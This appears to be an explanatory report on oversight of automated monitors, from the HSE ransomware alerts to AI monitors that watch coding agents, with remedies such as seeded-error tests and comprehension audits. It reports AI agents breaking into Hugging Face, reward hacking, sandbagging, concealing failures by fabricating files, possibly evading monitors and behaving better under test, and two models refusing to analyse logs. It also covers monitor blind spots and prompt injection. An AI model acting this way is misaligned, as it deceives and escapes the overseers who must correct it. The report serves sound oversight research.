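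On 12 May, the HSE's security provider emailed the HSE's security operations team about two servers and asked for a full scan, which the team ran the same day. On 13 May, the provider wrote again to report that the antivirus software had not dealt with threats on at least 16 systems. The emails had the subject line "Threat Not Handled". The security team asked the server team to restart the servers. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attackers set off their ransomware. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of the IT environment. Many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper.

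The client's staff had read the warning and acted on it within a day, but they treated it as a fault in some servers. A specialist would have taken Cobalt Strike on several servers at once to mean that a person was already inside the network and moving around. Scanning individual machines would not remove that person. Restarting them might not either, since the attackers had already arranged to keep their access to the first computer after a restart.

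PwC blames the HSE's lack of expertise to interpret the detections and its lack of any procedure for responding to them. The HSE had about 15 people in security roles, two of them students, and most had a background in general IT. It had a contract for emergency incident response but did not invoke it when the provider's emails arrived.

Another warning came from "Hospital A", PwC's name for a hospital on the same network. On the evening of 12 May, the hospital told the HSE that it had been compromised and that the activity seemed to come from the HSE. The HSE's IT staff investigated and wrongly concluded that Hospital A was attacking them. They did not connect the warning with the provider's emails.

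Four organisations thus had signs of the same attackers in the same week, and all four dealt with outside firms.

| Organisation | Warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Emails from its provider and a message from Hospital A | Scanned and restarted servers, and blamed Hospital A | Ransomware ran |
| Hospital C | Its own antivirus alerts | Asked its provider, which called the risk low | Ransomware ran |
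| Hospital A | Alerts of malicious activity | Hired incident responders and reset 4,500 passwords | No ransomware, though some data was exposed |
| Department of Health | An alert from its provider | Called the national cyber security centre and hired responders | Ransomware blocked on most systems |

Hospital C asked its provider the right question, but the provider wrongly concluded that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. The software had failed to quarantine the malicious files on two systems. A client with more expertise might also have asked how Cobalt Strike had got onto those systems.

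The Department of Health's response shows that a warning of less than a day could still be useful. But the comparison is very small, and protecting the HSE's 70,000 devices overnight would have been much harder. The HSE also had no effective security monitoring to lose, either in-house or outsourced. PwC recommended that it keep the monitoring service introduced after the attack, along with enough internal expertise to direct outside firms.

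*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, against an average of 207 elsewhere, and 130 days to recover, against an average of 70. The HSE appears to have detected the attack quickly only because the attackers revealed themselves. PwC also found unauthorised access dating from 14 December 2020, and counting from then would raise the detection time to 151 days.

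### Letting AI sort the alerts

An AI monitor can take over much of the first analyst's work. It can group duplicate alerts, collect related sign-ins, write a summary, and either recommend closing the case or close it. Analysts would typically keep the unclear cases, the calls to clients and any decision that could stop a service. With access to the hospital's calendars and test bookings, the AI might also work out why an engineer is signing in from Portugal. The provider would then know still more of what only the client used to know.

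Mandiant, a security vendor, calls AI a "force multiplier" for security teams, but this is an opinion without a measurement behind it. The results for penetration testing are firmer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that prototypes matched junior testers in 2025, and that newer models then raised one tool's success rate at least 16-fold. The first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI came in July 2026.

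These results don't carry over directly to triage. Anyone can check that a tester got into the system, but a triage tool that closes a real alert leaves no sign of its mistake.

Overall accuracy can hide such mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts come from real attacks. A tool that closes every alert is 99.9% accurate but misses all 10. A useful tool might pass 500 alerts to analysts, including 9 of the real ones. Real attacks would then make up 1.8% of the queue instead of 0.1%, which should help analysts stay attentive. But anyone checking the closed alerts would be looking for one real attack among 9,500.

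Attackers can also try to influence the triage tool, because it has to read emails and files they wrote. Happe and colleagues warn that AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the AI reads.

Happe and colleagues forecast that companies will prefer fully autonomous tools and give up human oversight. The common claim that removing entry-level work will end the training of senior analysts is also a forecast. It is plausible, since the accountants who joined AccComp around the time its software arrived never learned the difficult cases. But repeatedly closing the same harmless alert may teach very little, and juniors could learn more by investigating cases the AI cannot clearly classify.

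It is also too early to tell, because if AI began to replace junior analysts in 2025, the people who missed out on those jobs would still be fairly junior today. A client that outsourced its monitoring years ago has already given up the training those jobs provide, so the loss would affect providers first. It would affect clients later, when they tried to hire someone able to question a provider's advice. In 2021, PwC described people with these skills as scarce.

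## People overseeing AI monitors: developers' reports and early studies

AI companies also rely on AI monitors. Their engineers give coding and research tasks to AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own and produce far more text than anyone could read. Other AI systems read this text and raise alerts, and people look at the small share that these monitors flag. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors, which developers often build from their own models, as now the main form of oversight for the agents that companies use internally.

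The provider here is usually another team in the same company. Unlike the hypothetical hospital, a developer can open its own logs at any time, but the engineers who depend on the monitor still don't do the watching themselves.

### From an agent's work to a person

If an engineer at OpenAI asks an agent to speed up a program and leaves it running overnight, several layers of monitoring may stand between that run and a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes these layers. The first consists of activation probes, small detectors that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes while it works. The later layers are an AI model that reviews the run, an AI agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

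Probes are attractive because they take little enough compute to run on everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of models, so it stands to benefit from this result.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole run, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks fine. The monitor can pause the run and alert the engineer, who decides whether the agent may continue. The engineer is in much the same position as the hospital's IT lead at three in the morning, but also wants the program finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since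 tuned it to interrupt people less. Fewer false alarms should help people take the remaining alerts seriously. As with hospital alerts, though, users will complain when the monitor interrupts them needlessly but not when it fails to interrupt them.

OpenAI built this monitor after a long-running model, in limited use inside the company, did things that no earlier test had caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and later replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. But these situations came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the safeguards catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had noticed.

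OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside training models to behave as intended, confining them to closed environments and blocking some of their actions. In an outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the company's monitoring as it stood in July 2026. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activity is becoming more urgent, because outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

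### One run in twenty thousand

Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor analysed tens of millions of coding runs in its first five months, up to March 2026. None triggered the most severe alert, but about 1,000 triggered a moderate alert that people had to review. Many of those came from deliberate tests.

If the total was 20 million, people reviewed one run in 20,000. Reviewing alerts is a poor way to learn what normal runs look like, because reviewers see almost only runs that a machine has already marked as suspicious. A nurse, by contrast, sees dozens of stable patients for every one who is deteriorating.

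Seeing only flagged runs also limits what reviewers can add. They can dismiss false alarms, or real ones by mistake, but they cannot catch anything the monitor missed. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 bad runs and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 72. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 80.

People add to what a monitor detects only when they see runs that it passed. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among its checks on the system, and engineers may also notice odd behaviour while they use an agent. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which AI models examine how users respond in real conversations to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The method depends on users noticing that something is wrong and reacting to it, so if they become less attentive,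 the models have less evidence to use.

### How well AI reads other AI

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well five AI models could detect misbehaviour in agents' logs that human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms on 5% of harmless logs, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because researchers typically produce it by telling a model to underperform and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning.

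A 5% false-alarm rate would be unusable at OpenAI's scale, because 20 million harmless runs would set off a million false alarms. An auditor that catches 80% of harmful runs at the 5% rate has a d′ of 2.49. If the company raised the threshold until only one harmless run in 20,000 set off an alarm, the formula in Gan and Gan's model gives a new catch rate of Φ(2.49 − 3.89), or about 8%.

This calculation is rough. The normal curve is least reliable this far out in its tail, Hall and Thompson did not test OpenAI's monitor, and several layers of checks can do better than one. But it shows why a small number of alerts is hard to interpret, since well-behaved agents and an insensitive monitor both produce few. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a workable way to catch nearly every case.

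Hall and Thompson took up the question after an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the transcripts. According to Hall and Thompson, the team warned that it had delegated heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents", might not have caught all their errors, and would have had little protection if the agents had been deceptive.

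The team also found that one model often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Somebody must have compared the model's account with the transcript to discover this. Few people can make such comparisons well, and nobody has measured how many of these people an AI company needs.

### Engineers on overseeing agents

Researchers have learned much less about the people who oversee AI monitors than about the monitors themselves. When Anthropic studied its own engineers, they worried that using AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it. These engineers, who build the technology, are making an argument close to Bainbridge's. Their worry is not evidence that they have lost those skills.

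Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed experienced developers who oversee coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found even simple problems hard to fix. Experienced people also relied too much on agents when working just outside their own field, for example in a new programming language.

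Whether the developers were complacent in taking these shortcuts depends on how often the agents went wrong, which interviews cannot measure. If an agent follows its plan 99 times out of 100, reading the plan and spot-checking a few actions could be a sensible use of time.

Agents also ask for permission as they work, which creates a record of how often people approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose developers approved 90% of requests in January and 97% in June. They may have become careless, or they may have stayed careful while the share of bad requests fell from 10% to 3%.

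Interruptions are just as ambiguous. A developer who lets an agent run freely and stops it when something looks wrong may be watching more closely than one who clicks "yes" forty times an hour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also recording how long people take to review each request. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex actions get no more time than simple ones, attention is probably slipping. Review time is a better clue, but practice also makes people faster, so confirming that attention has slipped requires knowing which requests were bad.

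### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to supervise AI agents while the agents work, because developers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do and testing before release will miss some failures. The supervisor is usually also the user, who has a task to finish. They have to judge each step as an expert would, but more text arrives than they can follow, so they fall back on quick habits. Long use then wears down their critical thinking and their knowledge of the work.

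Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' approval. If tired people approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may make agents produce more of it, which would make careful review less likely.

The claim about attention is well supported. Volunteers watching gauges, medical students prescribing drugs and recruiters reading applications all checked less, or less well, when a machine was also checking or advising. An agent that is nearly always right and asks for approval dozens of times a day seems very likely to have the same effect.

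Evidence that people lose the underlying ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that the study had 54 participants and that a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis and reporting. They also describe a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who used AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey did not test whether participants could still think critically when they had to.

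Margondai and colleagues cite a review that offers weak evidence against Mitchell and colleagues. It covered 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, and found that those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. But people in better mental health may use more technology, and an older adult using a phone has little in common with someone approving an agent's changes to a database.

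In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the few developers who questioned the assistant about its code did best on the quiz. This hints that people who check an agent's work properly may keep learning, and that the danger is in approving work without reading it. The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" may therefore also be wrong about which activity does the harm.

No one has shown the training loop operating from end to end, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Research supports some of its links; for example, users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a further loss of human correction. But this shift would also weaken their loop, because training would depend less on a tired person's approval and more on the AI giving the feedback,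 including its mistakes.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The point about speed is fair, but it also means studies of how people oversaw last year's agents may soon be out of date.

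### How far the older evidence carries over

The Polish doctors, AccComp's longest-serving accountants and Bainbridge's operators had all done the work by hand before a machine took it over. Nobody has ever monitored millions of agents by hand. The number of runs grew along with the AI that reads them, so any lack of skill at this task isn't erosion. The overseers resemble nurses who qualify after the sepsis program arrives, except that they have no older colleagues to learn from.

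Many of the people who oversee AI monitors know the work that the agents are doing. Lopopolo, a software engineer, writes in *Aligned to whom?* (2026) of disliking the code that models write by default, and so hesitating to trust them in accounting or law, where an engineer cannot judge the result. Someone who has never been good at anything the models do would not have this warning. A company whose engineers stopped writing code could therefore lose that warning, although no monitoring job has depended on it before.

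People outside the developer may not be able to learn from the records either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution records or random-number settings needed to reproduce a run.

Another difference is the speed of improvement. AccComp used much the same software for seven years, while an AI company may replace its monitor several times in a year. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If monitors improve at a similar pace, a new one may catch problems that staff have forgotten how to catch before their loss of skill does any harm. But Gan and Gan's model implies that each improvement also gives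 the company less reason to maintain its staff's skill.

Knowledge of a particular monitor also goes out of date. For example, a reviewer who has learned that one version misreads sarcasm in engineers' messages has to start again with the next. A newer model can also be worse at the job. Hall and Thompson also tried to test Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to analyse the logs. Different instructions would probably have fixed this. But if a company switched its monitor to such a model and counted only the alerts, it could mistake refusals for a lack of suspicious activity.

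The monitored models are changing as well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A person's skill at spotting trouble in written reasoning may lose its value even if they practise it every day.

In the older studies, the monitor was quite different from what it watched, as a sepsis program is from a patient. But an AI monitor and the AI agent it watches may come from the same model, so both may make the same mistake about what is acceptable. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from chemistry, reported in 2023, in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own system's work. Models have improved enormously since then. Hall and Thompson have only begun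 to study whether current models judge models from the same company more leniently.

A monitor and an agent built from the same model could fail together, much as engineers at Optus and Nokia both dismissed their alarms for the same reason. This is a good reason to keep some people who can read an agent's run unaided. They don't need to be better than the monitor, as long as they make different mistakes.

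Agents may also respond to being watched. This would make them different from tumours, which do not hide from radiologists, and from network intruders, who do hide but are not trained on the monitor's verdicts. If a developer trained an agent to set off fewer alerts, the agent might stop misbehaving or might misbehave in ways that set off no alert, and the number of alerts would fall either way. Part of OpenAI's account covers monitoring agents without encouraging evasion, and Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions.

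Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that an agent could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and hide its failures there. The research they cite shows agents concealing failures, for example by fabricating files, but it does not show them working out a particular person's habits.

Tests of AI models are harder to trust than tests in radiology. Radiologists can practise on old scans because a cancer looks the same in a test as on the ward, but a model that treats a situation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being evaluated as an issue for fixed tests, and describes combining these tests with monitoring of real use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

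### Checks that people could not do alone

The argument for keeping human skill depends on unaided people being able to do something useful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm: people can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

A person could not take over from an AI monitor at this scale. If the transcripts METR analysed averaged a million tokens, they contained about a billion words in total. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them. Like the clinic whose technician has never read a log, METR lost very little by delegating the reading, because nearly all of the transcripts would otherwise have gone unread.

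AI can also let people check things that no unaided person could. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The method starts with two copies of the model. One writes a description of the activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

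Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it had interpreted a situation as a test. The model had not written this in the transcript, so no reviewer could have found it by reading more carefully. AI agents with access to the method were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

The translations also need checking. Training does not directly reward faithful translations, and the translator starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it might share that model's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods, but an engineer who only read the translations would have no way of knowing when they were wrong.

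A second monitor may catch more additional bad runs than a skilled person would. If one monitor catches 80% of bad runs and a second catches 80% of those the first misses, together they catch 96%. If the two have similar blind spots and the second catches only 20% of those misses, the total is 84%. If experts instead read 1% of the unflagged runs and never made a mistake, they would raise the total from 80% to 80.2%, and with 20 million runs they would have to read about 200,000.

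The value of unaided human skill depends mostly on whether it uncovers new kinds of failure. If an expert discovers that the monitor overlooks a whole class of misconduct, the company can correct the monitor for every later run. Wright's failed demonstration did this for the amiodarone alert. Human skill is nearly worthless when measured by the share of bad runs caught, but that share does not measure such discoveries.

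The strongest second check does not rely on a model's judgement. Ding and colleagues give the example of formal mathematics, where a proof-checking program accepts an AI's proof only if every step follows. A mathematician who has forgotten how to find errors in long proofs loses little protection, as long as someone still checks that the theorem is the one they wanted. Most of what agents do has no such checker. Software, for example, can pass all its tests and still do something its owner would never have approved.

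When a monitor fails, stopping the agents may be safer than having people try to take over its work. A hospital must keep treating patients while its sepsis program is down, but a developer can usually pause its agents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If no agent may run without a working monitor, the company loses time and money during a known outage, but nobody has to read logs under pressure. The rule will become expensive to follow as companies hand more of their work to agents, and it does not help when a monitor fails without anyone noticing.

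Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. An engineer who can halt an agent at any moment but cannot tell when they should is in that position.

monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test what they claim about their monitors. The claims include that monitors cover every internal use of agents and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. The evaluators have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. A small group of specialists could serve several developers, which may be more realistic than expecting every engineer to stay expert at reading agents' logs. Each developer would still need staff who understood its systems well enough to act on a warning, which Ireland's health service lacked when its provider's emails arrived.

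## Tested and required ways to keep the ability to notice failures

In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must keep working at the controls to maintain an active licence, and they take a test every year. Most other remedies for lost ability are newer or less demanding. Remedies also differ in what they protect, so one that addresses inattention does little for a client that has lost the only engineer who understood its servers.

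| Remedy | What it should keep | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shifts or flights | Practised skill | Recent practice goes with better manual flying, but the rules themselves count activity |
| Fake targets among real cases | Attention | Better detection in one laboratory version, with more false alarms |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Independent judgement | Less overreliance on AI in an experiment |
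| Tests with seeded errors | Knowledge of what people and monitor can detect | Standard methods, but the full protocol is only a proposal |
| Audits of whether staff understand their work | Shared understanding | A proposal, with data on review activity only |
| Legal duties on clients | Competence to supervise a provider or an AI system | Mainly records of staffing, training and procedures |

### Practice

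Gan and Gan describe the American reactor rules, which require each operator to do the job for at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, about a ninth of full-time work. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they return to normal duty. Operators also practise certain emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary.

The yearly test matters because an operator could sit through seven quiet shifts without learning much. A hospital could borrow this arrangement for its network. Its analysts would spend a few days each quarter reading logs without the provider's alerts, take an annual test, and work beside a colleague when returning after a long gap. But the benefit of the reactor rules has not been measured. Every American operator has to meet the same minimum, so there is no comparison group.

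American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Automation can fly a modern airliner from just after take-off until it lands, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The rule therefore does little to preserve manual flying skill, because a pilot could meet it with a few minutes of manual flying.

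There is good evidence that recent practice matters for flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to a runway, in which they had to follow radio beams by keeping needles centred on a display. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

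The researchers could not randomly assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so differences in age or usual aircraft might explain part of the gap. Still, they measured how well the pilots did the task, which a count of landings does not show. For a security team, the result suggests that whether an analyst has read logs recently may matter more than years of experience.

A pilot who steers well may still fail to notice that something is wrong. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner and colleagues, describes research by Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) on pilots who had not flown for four months. The pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly, including their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. A client needs similar skills when its monitor fails, and four months is one of the few measured intervals to compare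 with the invented rates in the formal models. But the pilots had stopped flying altogether, while a hospital's IT staff would still be doing related work.

People may not notice the decline in themselves. In research reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. The FAA's auditors give average scores from a 2010 study by the foundation, in which a score of 4 met the standard. The averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits to land.

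In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, the auditors found that the agency had no way to tell how often pilots did so and had not determined whether its advice had changed anything. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess that skill beyond listening for required callouts. A pilot can call out a setting without taking it in, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy down readings without taking them in. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice a change to the autopilot's settings, which would test detection directly.

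Recording what people do can also put them off practising. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid manual flying because they fear triggering alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. A security firm's analysts might likewise avoid practising unaided if the mistakes they made while doing so went into their performance reviews.

People can practice on simulators instead of doing routine work by hand. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. A simulator can also present rare cases that may not come up during a quiet week on the ward. But its designers have to think of those cases first. The accountants at AccComp could not have rehearsed a task that nobody remembered the software was doing.

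### Attention

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so security services add fake ones. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, quickly shows the screener whether they caught it, and keeps a running score.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. Adding a fake bomb to every fiftieth bag may have less effect, because targets would still be rare. Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes but still miss a bomb with a new design.

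The same method would suit analysts who check the alerts that an AI tool has closed. In the earlier example, one real attack was hidden among 9,500 closed alerts. Planting 190 fake attacks would raise the share of attacks to about 2% and show each analyst's detection rate within weeks. The fakes have to resemble real attacks closely, or analysts will learn to tell them apart.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Gan and Gan cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who tested prompts that make people think for themselves and found they can reduce overreliance on AI. The result concerns decisions made with an AI's help, so it doesn't show whether people who use such prompts for a year would do better without the AI, although the extra practice might help.

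These first answers also provide a record of how people perform unaided. At three minutes an alert, a team that handles 200 alerts a day would need ten hours a day to answer all of them first, or one hour to do so for a random tenth. The method suits still images and closed cases better than a live colonoscopy, where the software marks growths on the video as the doctor looks.

Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented automation bias. Making people accountable for the result may work better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experimental evidence from Mosier and colleagues (1996) that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Formal responsibility may not be enough to make people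 feel accountable, since AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their reports and still stopped checking them.

### Testing the people and the monitor

Gan and Gan propose a protocol that a client could use to find out what its staff can still detect. It tests the same people with and without the monitor, and then the monitor alone. All three tests use new cases for which independent reviewers have settled the correct answers. Some cases contain deliberately planted errors and others have none, so the tests measure false alarms as well as misses.

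In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff at the client with the middle monitor detect 50.0% of errors without the monitor and 91.1% with it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. These rates correspond to d′ values of 1.645 and 2.993. The squared values are 2.71 and 8.96, so the monitor adds 6.25. Untrained people would have a squared d′ of 0.25, so the staff's skill accounts for the other 2.46 of the 2.71.

Suppose the monitor scores 9 when tested alone, an invented result. It would then detect 91.2% of errors by itself, and the staff would be adding nothing. If the staff properly combined their own evidence with the monitor's, the total would be 11.71 and they would detect 96.2%. The shortfall could mean that staff defer to the monitor too readily, or that both rely on the same information. If the monitor gives only a pass or a fail, some of its evidence may never reach the staff.

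Repeating the monitor's own test can expose a silent failure if it uses new cases. The amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed after the drug's code changed. A permanent test patient created before the change would have kept the old code, so the alert would have kept working for that patient. Only a test patient added after the change, with the new code and more than a year on the drug, would have revealed the fault.

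The tests need many cases. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, the squared d′ for the middle client has a standard error of about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish its staff's 2.71 from the 8.56 they would need to catch 90% of errors unaided, but far too large to detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period without practice. By the same calculation, testing 50 people twice would reduce the standard error of their average change to about 0.16, but at five minutes a case, each test would take a person nearly 17 hours. The tests also measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

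When a test or a count shows a change, someone still has to work out why. Al Wahsh and colleagues reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic. An alert about isolating infectious patients began firing much more often in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of the hospital's universal mask requirement around that time. An outside provider that saw only the counts might never have considered the change in mask rules.

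This understanding took a lot of staff time. The core team met every two weeks and could call on a panel of more than thirty experts. The researchers did not report how many failures the hospital would otherwise have overlooked.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

A promise to retrain staff does not help with errors that arrive before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show how much extra skill a client needs to cover that period. Suppose the client needs a skill level of 1.00, loses 10% of its skill each period, and starts training when the monitor fails, but the training only begins to help four periods later.

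A client that starts with 1.00 has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have 1.00 left after three periods, it must start with 1.00 / 0.9³, or 1.372.

Staff need a skill of 8.31 on Gan and Gan's scale to catch 90% of errors without the monitor at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they start at that level, they catch only about 81% after three periods. To still catch 90% by then, they have to start at 11.40, which is enough to catch 96% at first.

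The reserve depends heavily on the rate of loss and the length of the wait, and few clients know either. If skill fades by 2% a period, 1.06 is enough. If it fades by 10% a quarter and rebuilding takes two years, as may have happened at AccComp, a client has to begin with 2.09. A six-hour interruption requires hardly any reserve. Staff who have to check everything by hand during a long interruption also get practice, and trainees who are close to finishing count towards the total.

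Gan and Gan also estimate the cost of requiring a minimum level of in-house skill. In their illustration, the client with the strongest monitor has costs of 0.701 a period, including the harm from missed errors. If it must also keep enough skill to catch half of all errors whenever the monitor fails, its costs rise by 0.106, or 15%. The new total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 for the client with the middle monitor, so a client is better off with the stronger monitor even after meeting the requirement.

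The client may not choose to do so, particularly if other people suffer most of the harm. With the strongest monitor, the same minimum adds 0.190 a period to the costs of a client that bears only 30% of the harm. A regulator or insurer might have to require it. These costs are in the model's own units, so a client can use them for comparison but not to set a budget.

### A trial that could measure the loss

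Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could supply the missing rates. Every team would eventually receive the monitor, in random order. With twelve hospital teams, for example, three could start each quarter. Researchers would test everyone before the first teams started, then switch the monitor off for a test every quarter.

Just before the last three teams started using the monitor, the first three would have used it for nine months. The researchers could then compare how well the two groups detect failures without it, at the same time of year and under the same national policies. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison. The analysis would still have to adjust for changes over time, because more teams would have the monitor in later quarters.

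Researchers could randomize a second time, giving some teams extra training. If those teams kept their ability to notice failures while the others lost it, training could replace the practice they lost to the monitor. Researchers would have to measure what people learned, since courses of equal length may not teach equally well.

Gan and Gan expect the random order to separate lost skill from changes in effort as well as from changes in patients. It would account for changes in patients, but a team that has grown used to the monitor may also try less hard in the tests. Researchers would need to give everyone the same strong reason to try, perhaps a payment for each seeded error they catch. The main drawback is that some teams wait months for a useful monitor. Large organisations usually install software in stages anyway, so choosing the order at random would often add little burden.

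### Asking people to explain their work

AI companies need a different kind of test, because their agents write much of the code that engineers are responsible for. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis.

An auditor chooses a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before telling the people responsible. Those people have to explain at short notice what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. Each important aspect must have at least one person who understands it. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

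If the team fails, it has to stop releases that depend on the work until it can show that it understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert on an important system leaves, the remaining contributors should get about two months to recover the lost understanding. This addresses a loss that tests of individual skill don't detect.

A company would only need to audit a random sample of its work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of 17 passes in a row is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only one piece in twenty would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The meetings might last ninety minutes, but providing the auditors is a larger burden because they need expert knowledge and months of access to the company.

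Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. For code with no detected AI use, the share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level. For code with signs of AI use, comments per line had fallen to 36% of that level.

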